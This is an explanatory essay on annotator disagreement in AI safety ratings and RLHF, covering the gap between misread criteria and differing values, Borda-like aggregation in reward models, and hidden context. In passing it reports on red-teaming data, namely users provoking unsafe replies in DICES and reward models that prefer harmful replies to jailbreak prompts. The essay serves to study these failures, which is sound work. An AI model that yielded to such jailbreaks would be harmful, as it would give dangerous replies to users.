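The team then edited texts to remove the concepts that had led the fitted model to predict "unsafe". If those concepts were the rater's real reasons, the rater's label should also have changed. The model's predictions matched the rater's labels on most of the edited texts, but some edits only added a disclaimer, which is a poor test.

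In another test, the team created two artificial raters by instructing a language model to label texts as "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and as "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. The method correctly showed that Alice's labels depended on drugs and Bob's on weapons. But a person could label texts as Alice did because she thought the task covered only drugs, or because she saw nothing wrong with weapons. Her labels would be the same in both cases, so the model fitted to them would be too.

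Oesterling and colleagues then analysed ratings from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. Users in these conversations had tried to provoke an AI model into giving unsafe replies, and raters were supposed to judge only the model's reply. The researchers added concepts that described what the user and the model did, such as "model: changing the subject", and compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

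There were three patterns among raters who labelled more conversations unsafe than the experts did. The last column of the table gives other explanations that the labels don't rule out.

| What some raters marked as unsafe | Explanation in the study | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with harmful words from the user, even when the reply was safe | They misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation | They think the model should refuse to engage with such a user |
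| Replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user | The policy is unclear about whether this is enough | They understand the policy but think the model has a duty to object |
| Replies that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic | The policy is unclear about such questions | They expect the question to lead to something worse |

The evidence for a misreading is strongest in the first row, especially if a rater marked even firm refusals as unsafe. It's hard to see what safer reply the model could have given, so the rater was probably judging the user's words. The explanations in the other two rows depend more on the researchers' judgement.

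Oesterling and colleagues also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The model replied kindly, talked about the wonders of nature and asked if the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the model recommended tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled the reply unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

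The study treats such group differences as differences in values. But the reply about Mount Everest also changes the subject, and when the researchers compared individual raters with experts, they attributed disagreement over such replies to an unclear policy. Nothing in the labels justifies explaining the disagreement between generations differently. Millennials may be more likely to think that "unsafe" covers a failure to correct a falsehood. The disagreement about tea could also be factual, if some raters thought tea might delay proper treatment.

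Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which raters disagree about what, but not why. It could still reduce the work needed for the direct tests. Instead of questioning all 123 people about 350 conversations, a designer could find the raters whose rules depend on the user's behaviour, remind them to judge only the reply, and have them rate a few of those conversations again.

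### What the shape of a split can show

Researchers sometimes also look at how the labels for an item divide. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) created seven collections of 1,500 items each. Five professional annotators labelled every item using detailed guidelines. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of items, and Ke and colleagues infer that people still partly agreed about most of the rest.

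This figure does not show that the guidelines were clear. Suppose a guideline has two readings, half of all annotators adopt each one, and the readings lead to different labels for a certain kind of item. Five annotators chosen at random will all share a reading only 1 time in 16. The rest of the time they will split four to one or three to two, but they will never give five different labels, even though the guideline is badly unclear.

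In three of the seven collections, a five-way split was impossible because annotators had only two or three labels to choose from. One of these, a set of medical texts with two labels, had the lowest agreement, with a kappa of 0.39. In collections with more labels, the absence of five-way splits is evidence against random guessing. Five people who guessed among 15 equally likely labels would all differ about 47% of the time.

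A two-way split can result from different readings of the task, but also from opposed values, different beliefs or an ambiguous item. The designer can learn more by checking whether the same annotators take the same sides on many items, and what those items have in common. If one group always says "harmful" when a reply is rude but safe, its members share either a reading of the task or a strong dislike of rudeness, and the designer has to ask them which it is.

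Ke and colleagues had ten annotators try out their guidelines on about 50 items from each collection, answered their questions, and revised the guidelines. They say this process ensures that any remaining disagreement reflects "genuine task difficulty" and not inconsistent readings of the guidelines. They could test this by having the same ten people label the pilot items again, five with the original guidelines and five with the revised ones, and each write down the question they thought they were answering. If those with the revised guidelines still described different questions, the revision had not removed every difference in reading.

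## When settling the meaning of a criterion takes a moral side

For criteria such as "harmful", "fair" and "respectful", a difference in reading can look like a difference in values. Ruth might learn that the requester used "harmful" to mean "likely to cause injury" and still think it wrong to leave out insults. If different readings of moral words are always differences in values, interpretive disagreement about those words is just a kind of disagreement in attitude.

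### Persuasive definitions and essentially contested concepts

Stevenson's 1938 paper "Persuasive Definitions" describes how a person can take a side by defining a word. Some words both describe people and praise them. Suppose a town calls people "cultured" if they have read widely and know the arts, and admires them for it. A speaker who thinks the town overrates book-learning says that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. If the town accepts this definition, "cultured" will still be praise, but the town will now give it to people for their imaginative sensitivity.

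Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, credit Stevenson with noticing that settling what a word means takes a moral side in many seemingly ordinary disputes. The same can happen in guidelines. A requester who writes "A reply is truly harmful only if it could injure someone" invites raters to stop condemning insults. Raters remain free to condemn them if the requester instead writes "For this task, tick 'harmful' only if the reply could injure someone."

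The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that each side has good reasons for its view but no argument settles the dispute. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. Each names a valued achievement with several parts, which people rank differently. One person may call a country democratic mainly because voters can remove the government, and another mainly because citizens have equal power.

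"Fair" fits this description well. If an assistant suggests splitting an inheritance equally between a rich sister and a poor one, one rater may call the reply fair because the shares are equal, while another may call it unfair because the poor sister needs more. But Gallie also required each side to know that others contest its use of the word. A rater who works alone may not know that others read "fair" differently, so her use of the word doesn't by itself show that she has taken a side.

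### Real disagreement without a shared meaning

The best-known example in this debate comes from R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals whose word "good" is, like his, a general term of praise. He applies it to people who are meek and gentle, and they apply it to people who are bold and collect many scalps. (Plunkett and Sundell discuss the case because of its influence, and reject its stereotype of native peoples.)

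Most readers feel that the missionary and the cannibals disagree. Hare concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good". If the word meant something like "doing no murder" to the missionary and "producing the most scalps" to the cannibals, both could be right and they would have nothing to argue about. Hare thought this shared meaning was the attitude the word expresses.

Plunkett and Sundell argue that two people can really disagree without meaning the same thing by their words. On their account, people disagree when they accept things, such as beliefs or plans, that make incompatible demands on them, however they express the conflict. For example, one person says, "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom," and another replies, "No, there are two." On a common though disputed theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. The speakers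 still disagree, because the first has conveyed that there is exactly one.

The speakers in that example mean the same thing by their words, but speakers in other disputes don't. For example, Oscar and Callie taste a chili they are cooking. He says it's spicy and she says it isn't, although they agree about how it tastes. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that each is using a different threshold for "spicy" and pressing the other to adopt their own. The threshold matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they call a dish spicy. This is a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word to argue about how they should use it.

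The same can happen with words that have no sliding threshold. Callers to a sports radio show argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. They knew his record, but some used "athlete" to include animals and others did not.

Two people may disagree about whether waterboarding is torture because they define torture differently. One uses the United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to punish or to get information. The other follows a definition the US Justice Department once used, which required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function. Each may be right under their own definition, but they still face the serious question of which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

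Raters never talk to one another, so they don't negotiate in this way. But Plunkett and Sundell hold that people can have the underlying disagreement before they meet. They imagine Bob and Chris living on different planets. On one planet, "morally right" means producing the most happiness overall, and on the other, it means obeying Kant's moral law. Bob and Chris already disagree about which of these ideas should guide how people treat each other. Ruth and Daniel could likewise disagree about what the label "harmful" should be for, though neither knows the other exists.

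### The argument against a separate third source

These ideas support an argument that interpretive disagreement about moral words is not a source of its own:

1. Raters read a moral word as they do because of what they think the word should do, such as getting certain replies removed.
2. A view about what the word should do expresses a value.
3. Raters with different readings therefore have different values.
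4. A requester who clarifies the word chooses one of the readings, and so decides a moral question.
5. Interpretive disagreement about moral words is therefore disagreement in attitude.

Plunkett and Sundell do not draw this conclusion. They claim only that many disputes could be metalinguistic, and they say little about people who have simply misunderstood an instruction.

### Whether raters choose their readings

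Many raters have no purpose in mind for the word and take it in the first sense that occurs to them. Oesterling and colleagues mention a policy against "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether it covers quotations used for teaching. A rater might flag a history lesson that quotes a racist slogan just because she hadn't thought about quotation. If the requester tells her that quotations are allowed, she may change the label and think no more about it.

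Raters can also get their interpretation of a criterion from the instructions. For example, Wessel and colleagues shifted ratings of linguistic bias by randomly assigning people different definitions. But raters given a term without a definition have to decide what it means, and they may rely on their values to do so.

Some raters do choose. Suppose Ruth once moderated a forum for teenagers and saw how insults affected them. She believes the company will remove whatever she marks as harmful, so she marks every insult. Her marks are then partly votes on how assistants should behave, and the opening premise is true of her.

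It is hard to say how common raters like this are. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that most people can apply a standard someone else has written, but each set of instructions went to different people, so it couldn't show whether anyone gave up their own reading. People may also follow a rule because they are paid to, even if they think it is a bad one.

### Whether the choice expresses a value

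A rater who does choose a reading may have no moral reason for it. Plunkett and Sundell give the example of a biologist and a chef who disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit. Plunkett and Sundell think the biologist's use is better in a biology classroom because it groups things that belong together in nature. In a later paper, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), they add that people may judge a proposed meaning by moral, scientific or practical standards, and that the same person may switch standards between contexts.

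In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques (2017) uses this flexibility to object to a stronger claim by Sundell (2016), that metalinguistic negotiation could explain disputes about taste and beauty in general. She argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a dispute about values.

To show that it is not sufficient, she imagines an ignorant and sexist art critic who has always refused to praise a painter, although her work is exceptional. The painter seduces him, and he writes that her painting is beautiful. His new use of "beautiful" serves his interests, but he isn't responding to the painting. If people may settle how to use a word by any interests they have, they can negotiate about "beautiful" without caring about beauty. Similarly, a rater who must write an explanation for every "yes" may settle on a narrow reading of "harmful" so that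 he has less to write.

To show that negotiation is not necessary, Marques describes two people who agree about all the formal features of a painting but disagree about whether it is beautiful. They may not be in the same conversation or share a goal, and they may have no view about how others should use the word. She also cites experiments in which words such as "beautiful" depended less on the immediate situation than "tall" did. Ruth and Daniel are in a similar position when they read "harmful" the same way but disagree about whether a small humiliation counts against a reply.

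Both points have partial replies. Rast (2017), in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts Marques's main objection but notes that it defeats only the stronger claim and leaves open the weaker one, that many disputes about values are metalinguistic. Since Plunkett and Sundell allow standards of any kind, they can also accept that some negotiations have nothing to do with morality. Against the second point, they could say that strangers may disagree about which concept to use before they speak, as Bob and Chris do. This reply works only if the strangers have a view on that question, and the two people looking at the painting need not have one.

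A defender of the argument could define "value" broadly, but the premise would then no longer show that the raters disagree about anything moral. Stevenson counted any disposition for or against something as an attitude, so even a wish to avoid typing would qualify. In this broad sense, the raters' opposed attitudes are about how to use a label, and they may dislike the rude reply equally.

Raters can also choose different readings for the same moral reason. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both want the company to rewrite rude replies rather than block them. Ruth believes that replies marked "harmful" go to an editor, so she counts insults as harmful. Daniel believes the company blocks those replies, so he doesn't count insults as harmful. Each chose the reading they thought would lead to the outcome they both want. They disagree in belief about the company's procedure, and an email from the company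 could settle it.

### Whether people reason from the label's effects

Rast agrees that many disputes about values concern the meanings of words, but thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards. In his view, people normally condemn and punish torture because of what torture is, rather than first deciding what to punish and then calling it torture.

He presents a dilemma about the word's existing social role, meaning how people treat whatever they call torture. If this role settles what counts as torture, then in a society that openly accepts torture, a defender of waterboarding would have no reason to resist the United Nations definition, since nobody would punish waterboarding under that name. Yet the two sides would still have something to argue about, namely whether waterboarding is torture. If the role does not settle the question, each side promotes the definition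 that suits its view on whether waterboarding should be punished, and they keep talking past each other.

Rast suggests that people in such disputes are usually trying to describe something correctly. They share a loose "core meaning", which is enough for everyday purposes, and argue about a "noumenal meaning", or what the word really stands for. "Atom" meant an indivisible particle until physicists split atoms and people had to revise the definition. Someone who argues that waterboarding is torture should similarly show that the narrow definition leaves out much of what people commonly understand by torture, and that waterboarding has the features it leaves out. Rast admits that experts may not agree about value words, and that a word can fail to stand for anything real.

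Plunkett and Sundell answer part of this by distinguishing what people argue about from why they argue. Martha and George argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car together, but their argument is still about Subarus. Similarly, someone may join a dispute about "torture" because they want waterboarding punished, without offering that wish as a reason. Rast also quotes Plunkett conceding in 2015 that objective facts might settle questions about which concepts to use. Their remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis, since Rast thinks the "best" use of a word should primarily mean the one that best captures reality.

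Rast's complaint is useful for ratings because raters can reason in either direction. Ruth might label insults "harmful" because she thinks humiliation is a real injury, or because that label is the only way to get them removed. A designer could tell a random half of the raters that the company will delete any reply marked "harmful", and tell the other half that it will only count those replies. If the two halves label insults differently, some raters are choosing labels for their consequences. If they don't, the raters' values may still have shaped what they think harm is.

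### Whether clarifying a word decides a moral question

A requester can define a criterion for a task without settling what is morally right. For example, they can define "harmful" as likely to cause injury, add a separate box for offence, and decide later how much each should matter. Raters can then use both boxes without changing their views on insults.

Whether a definition takes a moral side depends largely on how the requester uses the labels. If the company trains its assistant to avoid only replies marked "harmful", leaving insults out of the definition helps determine how the assistant will treat people. The company has then made a moral choice, even if the person who wrote the definition thought they were just tidying up the wording.

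The requester could also rename the box "risk of injury", so that people outside the project would be less likely to read that 2% of replies were "harmful" and assume that the other 98% were kind. Plunkett and Sundell explain that people may resist such a change because a word like "athlete" or "freedom" carries esteem with the public, which a campaigner would lose by giving up the word. They think paraphrase suits a seminar better than a political rally. A rating task should be closer to the seminar, unless raters think the label is their only way to influence the company.

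Even when a clarification decides a moral question, the raters' original disagreement may not have been only about values. Values can explain why raters disagree without being what they disagree about. Ruth's values may explain why she asked whether the reply was offensive, but she and Daniel still answered different questions. If they agree on the answers to both, their disagreement about this reply is purely interpretive.

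The argument therefore fails as a general claim about moral words, but it is correct about some raters. For them, a clearer definition will change the label without resolving the moral disagreement.

### One rule read both ways

Oesterling and colleagues use a rule from an AI constitution to show how unclear wording and differences in values can be hard to separate. The rule requires replies to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". They argue that the wording is ambiguous, but that any clarification would involve choosing whose understanding of these values takes priority.

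Clarifying the rule is sometimes harmless. Suppose a woman new to a town asks how to make friends, and the assistant suggests a choir. Ruth marks the reply as failing the rule because she takes "brotherhood" to mean comradeship between men, while Daniel takes it to mean goodwill between people and marks the reply as complying. When the requester explains that the word covers everybody, Ruth, who had no wish to keep women out of the choir, says she had wondered about that and changes her answer.

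The word "and" causes a similar problem. One rater may require a reply to encourage all three things, and another may accept any one of them. The requester can fix this with one sentence, and few raters would morally object to either version.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to draft rules for a club that admits only people born in his valley. The assistant drafts them and praises the members' loyalty to one another. Ruth says the reply violates the criterion on brotherhood, because she takes brotherhood to mean fellowship that leaves nobody out. Daniel says the reply complies, because he takes it to mean the bond between people who share a life. Both know that the club excludes newcomers and that its members look after each other.

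If the requester writes that brotherhood means fellowship with everyone, Daniel understands the definition but objects to it, because he thinks close communities are valuable and an assistant shouldn't treat them as suspect. If the requester adopts Daniel's meaning, Ruth objects that the assistant will praise people for shutting others out. Each might say that the other's idea is not "true" brotherhood, which is how Stevenson's persuasive definitions often begin.

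Dropping the word would make the rule easier to apply. With "Do not praise a group for excluding people," both raters would be answering the same question, and they would probably agree. Daniel would still oppose the rule. The other two values can also conflict here, because the members' freedom to choose their company limits the newcomers' equality. The requester can't rank the two without taking a side.

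Oesterling and colleagues are therefore right about the club, but "any clarification" is too strong. The same word in the same rule led to a plain misunderstanding about the choir and a moral disagreement about the club. The wording of the criterion won't show which of the two has occurred, so a designer has to look at particular raters and items.

### Readings given up and readings defended

A practical way to separate these cases is to tell raters what the requester meant and see whether they give up their own reading or defend it. A rater gives up her reading if she drops it after learning what the requester intended and has no objection to that meaning. She defends it if she understands the intention but still thinks the word or rule should follow her own reading.

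This matches Plunkett and Sundell's distinction between disputes about what a word means and disputes about what it should mean. A rater who gives up a reading was at most mistaken about what the requester meant, while a rater who defends it has a view about what the requester should have meant.

The designer should state the intended meaning without arguing for it, then ask raters separately what label they would give under that meaning and whether they object to it, and why. The new label alone won't show whether a rater objects, since she can follow a definition she thinks is wrong. The designer should not ask raters whether they disagree about a word or about morality, because Plunkett and Sundell doubt that ordinary speakers have reliable intuitions about such fine distinctions. Raters can usually say what they object to, however.

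Suppose Ruth first read "harmful" as "offensive", and the designer now tells her it means "likely to cause injury". The table shows how to interpret some of her possible replies.

| Ruth's response | Her first reading | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "I thought you wanted insults as well. I'll change it." | Given up | Interpretive disagreement |
| "I'll change it, but nobody should have to put up with insults, so they ought to count." | Defended | Interpretive disagreement about the label, with a difference in attitude behind it |
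| "I'll change it, but your meaning takes far too long to check." | Defended | A practical objection |
| "I won't change it. Insults like this make people ill." | Given up, if she accepts the new question | Disagreement in belief, or a different reading of "injury" |

The reasons for an objection matter as much as the objection itself, because a designer who treated every objection as a difference in values would misclassify the last two responses.

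The test is not conclusive. Ruth may have read "harmful" carelessly at first and formed a moral view only when she saw what the requester had left out. In that case, her objection doesn't show that her values caused the original rating. She may also give up a reading too easily because the person asking pays her. An anonymous form, or a question from someone outside the project, would make it safer to object.

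The test also works only if the requester already had an intention that the designer can report to Ruth. If the requester never considered whether insults count, whatever the designer tells Ruth is a new decision, and her response shows only whether she accepts it.

The test also can't show who is right. Daniel may defend his idea of brotherhood because he has thought about close communities more carefully than the requester, or because he has never been a newcomer in one.

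## What goes wrong when the source is mislabelled

A researcher who misjudges why raters disagree can report a difference in values between people who only read the question differently. They can also blame unclear wording for a difference in values, and write a rule that removes that difference from the data.

### A gap between groups that comes from one word

Suppose researchers show an assistant's reply to 100 people in each of two towns, Ashby and Milford, and ask, "Is the reply harmful?" All 200 people think the reply is offensive, and none thinks it is dangerous. In Ashby, 70 people read "harmful" as "offensive" and 30 read it as "dangerous". In Milford, the numbers are reversed.

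| Question | "Yes" in Ashby | "Yes" in Milford | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply harmful? | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Is the reply offensive? | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Is the reply dangerous? | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A researcher who asked only the first question might conclude that people in Ashby care more about harm, but the answers to the other two questions show that the towns have the same opinion of the reply.

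The size and direction of the gap depend on the reply. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the two towns that read "harmful" as "offensive". Let o be the share of people who find a reply offensive and d the share who find it dangerous. If o and d are the same in both towns and do not depend on how people read the question, then:

gap = (p₁ − p₂)(o − d)

For the reply above, this is (0.7 − 0.3)(1 − 0), or 40 points. For a polite reply that everyone considers dangerous, it is −40 points, and Milford's raters seem to care more about harm. Two studies of the same towns could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used rude replies and the other used polite but dangerous ones. A reversal like this should make a researcher suspicious, but it could also occur if Ashby's raters really did mind insults more and Milford's minded injuries more.

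Different readings can also hide a real difference. Suppose 60% of people in Ashby and 40% in Milford find another reply offensive, and nobody finds it dangerous. If half of Ashby and three quarters of Milford read "harmful" as "offensive", and the rest read it as "dangerous", 30% of each town will answer "yes", and the researcher will miss the 20-point difference in how many people find the reply offensive.

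Different groups could plausibly read a task differently, because people learn how to use words from those around them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that ambiguous language can lead different groups to interpret the same text in systematically different ways. An ambiguous word in the instructions could have the same effect.

### What studies of group values need to check

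Researchers who infer groups' values from their ratings have to assume that every group answered the same question. Oesterling and colleagues had reason to doubt this for the DICES conversations, where some raters judged the user's words as well as the model's reply. When they later compared demographic groups, they fitted a model to the majority label within each group, and their account of this step does not mention leaving those raters out. A few of them could change a group's label. If 9 of 20 people in a group object to a reply, the majority label is "safe", but it becomes "unsafe" if two others tick "unsafe" because of what the user wrote.

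Oesterling and colleagues checked that each group's distinctive rules described a real pattern in its labels. Among conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, they calculated the share that only the first group's distinctive rules would identify. A high share shows that the pattern is real, but the pattern could still come from a shared reading of the task. The researchers also suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that a safety policy covers whatever any group finds harmful. If one of those rules came from raters who judged the user's words instead of the reply, the new policy would count a firm refusal as unsafe.

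To be comparable, groups also need to rate the same items under the same instructions. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), native speakers judged whether 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic were sexist. Each dialect had its own three raters, its own comments and its own examples in the guidelines. This suits a study of disagreement within a dialect. But if Moroccan raters had called more comments sexist than Egyptian raters, the cause could have been the comments, the examples or the individual raters. Bazaid and Zubiaga accept that a comparison between communities would need additional ratings of the same comments.

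A study of group values should therefore ask a sample from each group the narrower questions about offence and danger, plus an overall question that avoids the disputed word, such as "Should the company withhold this reply?" If the 40-point gap shrinks to 5 points on all three questions, most of it came from the groups reading "harmful" differently.

### A ranking that nobody holds

AI developers often train a reward model on combined comparisons from many raters, then train the assistant to produce replies that the model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), assumes that the rating task validly captures a preference each rater has. The assumption fails if raters answer different questions, which can easily happen when nobody has told them what "better" means. According to *On the Role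 of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many projects leave the criteria underspecified, especially when the raters are experts, and expect the reward model to learn them from the raters' choices.

Suppose 100 raters compare three replies, X, Y and Z, and choose the "better" one in each pair. Fifty-five read "better" as "more helpful" and rank the replies X, Y, Z. The other 45 read it as "safer" and rank them Y, Z, X. A Borda count is a voting method that gives a reply two points for each first place and one for each second.

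| Reply | Points from "more helpful" | Points from "safer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55 × 2 = 110 | 45 × 0 = 0 | 110 |
| Y | 55 × 1 = 55 | 45 × 2 = 90 | 145 |
| Z | 55 × 0 = 0 | 45 × 1 = 45 | 45 |

The result is Y, X, Z, which matches neither the helpfulness ranking nor the safety ranking. All 100 raters might agree that X is the most helpful and Y the safest, in which case there is no disagreement for the count to resolve.

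Y could still be a sensible compromise between helpfulness and safety, but nobody has decided how much each should matter. The weighting depends on how many raters happened to read "better" as "more helpful". If p is the share who did, X receives 2p points per rater and Y receives p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p, so X wins when p is more than two thirds. A developer who hired another 100 raters, 70 of whom read "better" as "more helpful", would train the assistant to prefer X, although nobody's opinion of the replies had changed.

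The same thing can happen when people understand the question. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, although most of the group put blue first. These people have different favourites, so it makes sense to ask which voting rule would treat them fairly. A fairer voting rule would be the wrong remedy for raters who read "better" differently, because they were voting on different questions.

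### Why a reward model behaves like a Borda count

Developers do not set out to count points. They usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives reply a a score r(a) and predicts how often raters will prefer it to reply b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The larger a's lead, the closer the prediction is to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains the connection with Borda under ideal conditions, where the developer knows how often people prefer each reply to every other reply and the model can give each reply any score. With the best-fitting scores, the model predicts the correct average success rate for each reply against the others. Since a reply with a higher score also has a higher predicted average, the scores rank the replies by average success, which is the Borda order.

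If raters compare each pair of X, Y and Z equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for Y, 0 for X and −0.99 for Z. The model then predicts that 63% of raters prefer Y to X, although only 45% do. It gets the averages right, but no set of three scores can reproduce all the comparisons.

Taking a majority vote on each pair first leads to a different mistake. X beats both Y and Z by 55 to 45, and Y beats Z by 100 to 0, so the order becomes X, Y, Z. As Halpern and colleagues explain, fitting the model to majority labels ranks replies by how many of these pairwise votes they win. The developer would get a coherent ranking for helpfulness but would not learn that 45 raters had been judging safety.

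The Borda result depends on how ratings are collected. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that RLHF follows the majority when only one person labels each comparison. Using one rater per comparison may change which reply wins, but the developer still has no record of which question each rater answered.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data the reward model receives, such as a rater's identity, income or mood, or the objective the rater had in mind. The paper proves that a standard reward model combines preferences across hidden contexts by Borda count.

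The researchers tested the idea on comparisons published by Anthropic. Raters had instructions to choose the more helpful and honest reply in half of these, and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both together, without indicating which instructions applied. They also trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each reply. These models produce r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains, and a lower r² means more hidden context.

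| Training data | r² | Preferred the harmful reply to a trick prompt | Chose the reply raters found more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The third column covers "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful reply. The combined model preferred the harmful reply about a quarter of the time, far more often than the model trained on harmlessness alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that a harmful reply often seems more "helpful" than a refusal, so mixing the two objectives makes the assistant easier to trick.

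The raters in this experiment had different instructions, so they did not misread anything. But raters who were all told to choose the "better" reply could divide in the same way, and Siththaranjan and colleagues say that people who interpret instructions differently may in effect be labelling for different objectives. A developer can separate the two halves of Anthropic's data because someone recorded which instructions applied, but nobody normally records how each rater interpreted "better".

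Their remedy is to judge a reply by a score near the bottom of its predicted range. In one version, this reduced the preference for harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at recognising helpful ones. But the method does not show why the range was wide. It penalises the reply whether raters read the task differently, held different values or were not paying attention.

### Later work on mixed preferences

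Later research has recognised that how a rater reads the task can be hidden context. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the rubric a rater used as one form of hidden context, along with the type of rater and the situation.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose settling the context before judging the replies. They built more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preferred reply. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay gives verified nutritional facts under one criterion and discusses the effect on the food industry under another. Existing models chose better when given the criterion, but they sometimes ignored it.

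A developer could ask raters which reply is more helpful and, separately, which is safer, and then decide openly how much each answer counts. Pitis and colleagues show that the error in a model's preference cannot exceed the sum of two parts, one from misjudging the replies in a given context and the other from assuming the wrong context. Better judges can reduce only the first part, so if raters have been guessing what "better" means, the developer needs to reduce the second.

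Other proposals assume that raters who disagree are different kinds of people. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of decisions about humanitarian aid, learns several sets of priorities and uses recorded facts about people to choose between them. Its designers warn that a single reward for many cultures could produce a rule that no culture holds. Their method would separate different readings of the task only if those readings happened to correlate with a recorded fact, such as a rater's country. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends finding clusters in rater disagreement and treating them as types of user. If Ruth read "better" as "safer" and Daniel read it as "more helpful", Ruth might get a more cautious assistant than Daniel does, even though they want the same one.

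*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections in which raters had compared AI replies. Raters clearly disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, yet standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference for these pairs as for those on which raters agreed. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to individual tastes. The most common cause was reply length, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements sampled from the first collection and 44% from the second. But raters in the second collection had to score "overall helpfulness". Two of them could enjoy the same long reply equally and disagree only about whether extra detail counts as help, so without their reasons, calling this a difference in taste is a guess.

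### A rule that removes a difference in values

Researchers can also blame the wording of a task for a disagreement between raters who understood it. Suppose 100 raters read "harmful" the same way, but 40 think a small humiliation is enough to make a reply harmful. If the researchers added the rule "Do not count hurt feelings", all the ratings would match, and someone who used the data later might conclude that none of the raters minded the humiliation.

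Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that builds an assistant for students applying to American colleges and asks its customers which information they find helpful. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families pay for college. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often. A designer who noticed the split in the feedback might add the rule "Judge what would help a typical applicant." This would make the ratings consistent, but it would harm poorer students, who had understood "helpful" correctly and needed the information.

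### The case for keeping disagreement

Many language researchers oppose removing disagreement from data. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga, Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the items rather than rater mistakes. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) criticises proposals to clean up test data or test models only on items that raters found easy. It argues that this discards information, hides how difficult the task is, and is unnecessary because researchers can already compare a model's answers with the full spread of human answers.

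Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the raters' views cannot all be right. She argues that variation affects every stage of building a model. If developers train and test a model against a single answer, they may never notice that they have left out other reasonable answers. Some researchers, known as perspectivists, want to preserve differences between raters for this reason. Khurana and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this approach, which records several perspectives during rating, from a strong version, which also includes them in the model's output.

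These arguments do not justify keeping every difference. Basile and colleagues say their list of sources applies "assuming the task is properly defined". Plank excludes errors, but her definition covers any plausible variation in labels, including Ruth's "yes" and Daniel's "no" when they differ only because they read "harmful" differently.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much is lost by picking a single best answer. Twenty Malaysians judged AI replies to 107 prompts about local life, with three replies and three raters per prompt. Raters could accept as many replies as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority, so choosing one winner would discard a reply that most raters accepted.

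That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if raters had accepted replies at random at their overall rate of 65%, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-approved replies. The raters' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded replies had real support. The study also gives an example of disagreement that need not involve values. One person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. They may agree about all the history but take "Malaysia" to mean different things.

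Bazaid and Zubiaga trained some models on rater disagreement, using the proportion of raters who chose each label. These models matched the raters better on disputed comments but worse on comments where the raters had been unanimous.

### The case for one standard

Some decisions have to be consistent even when people disagree, so a platform has good reason to use prescriptive annotation. If two users post the same insult and moderators remove only one of the posts, the user whose post was removed can reasonably complain of unfair treatment. Users also need to know the rule before they post, and someone who hears an appeal needs a rule to check the decision against.

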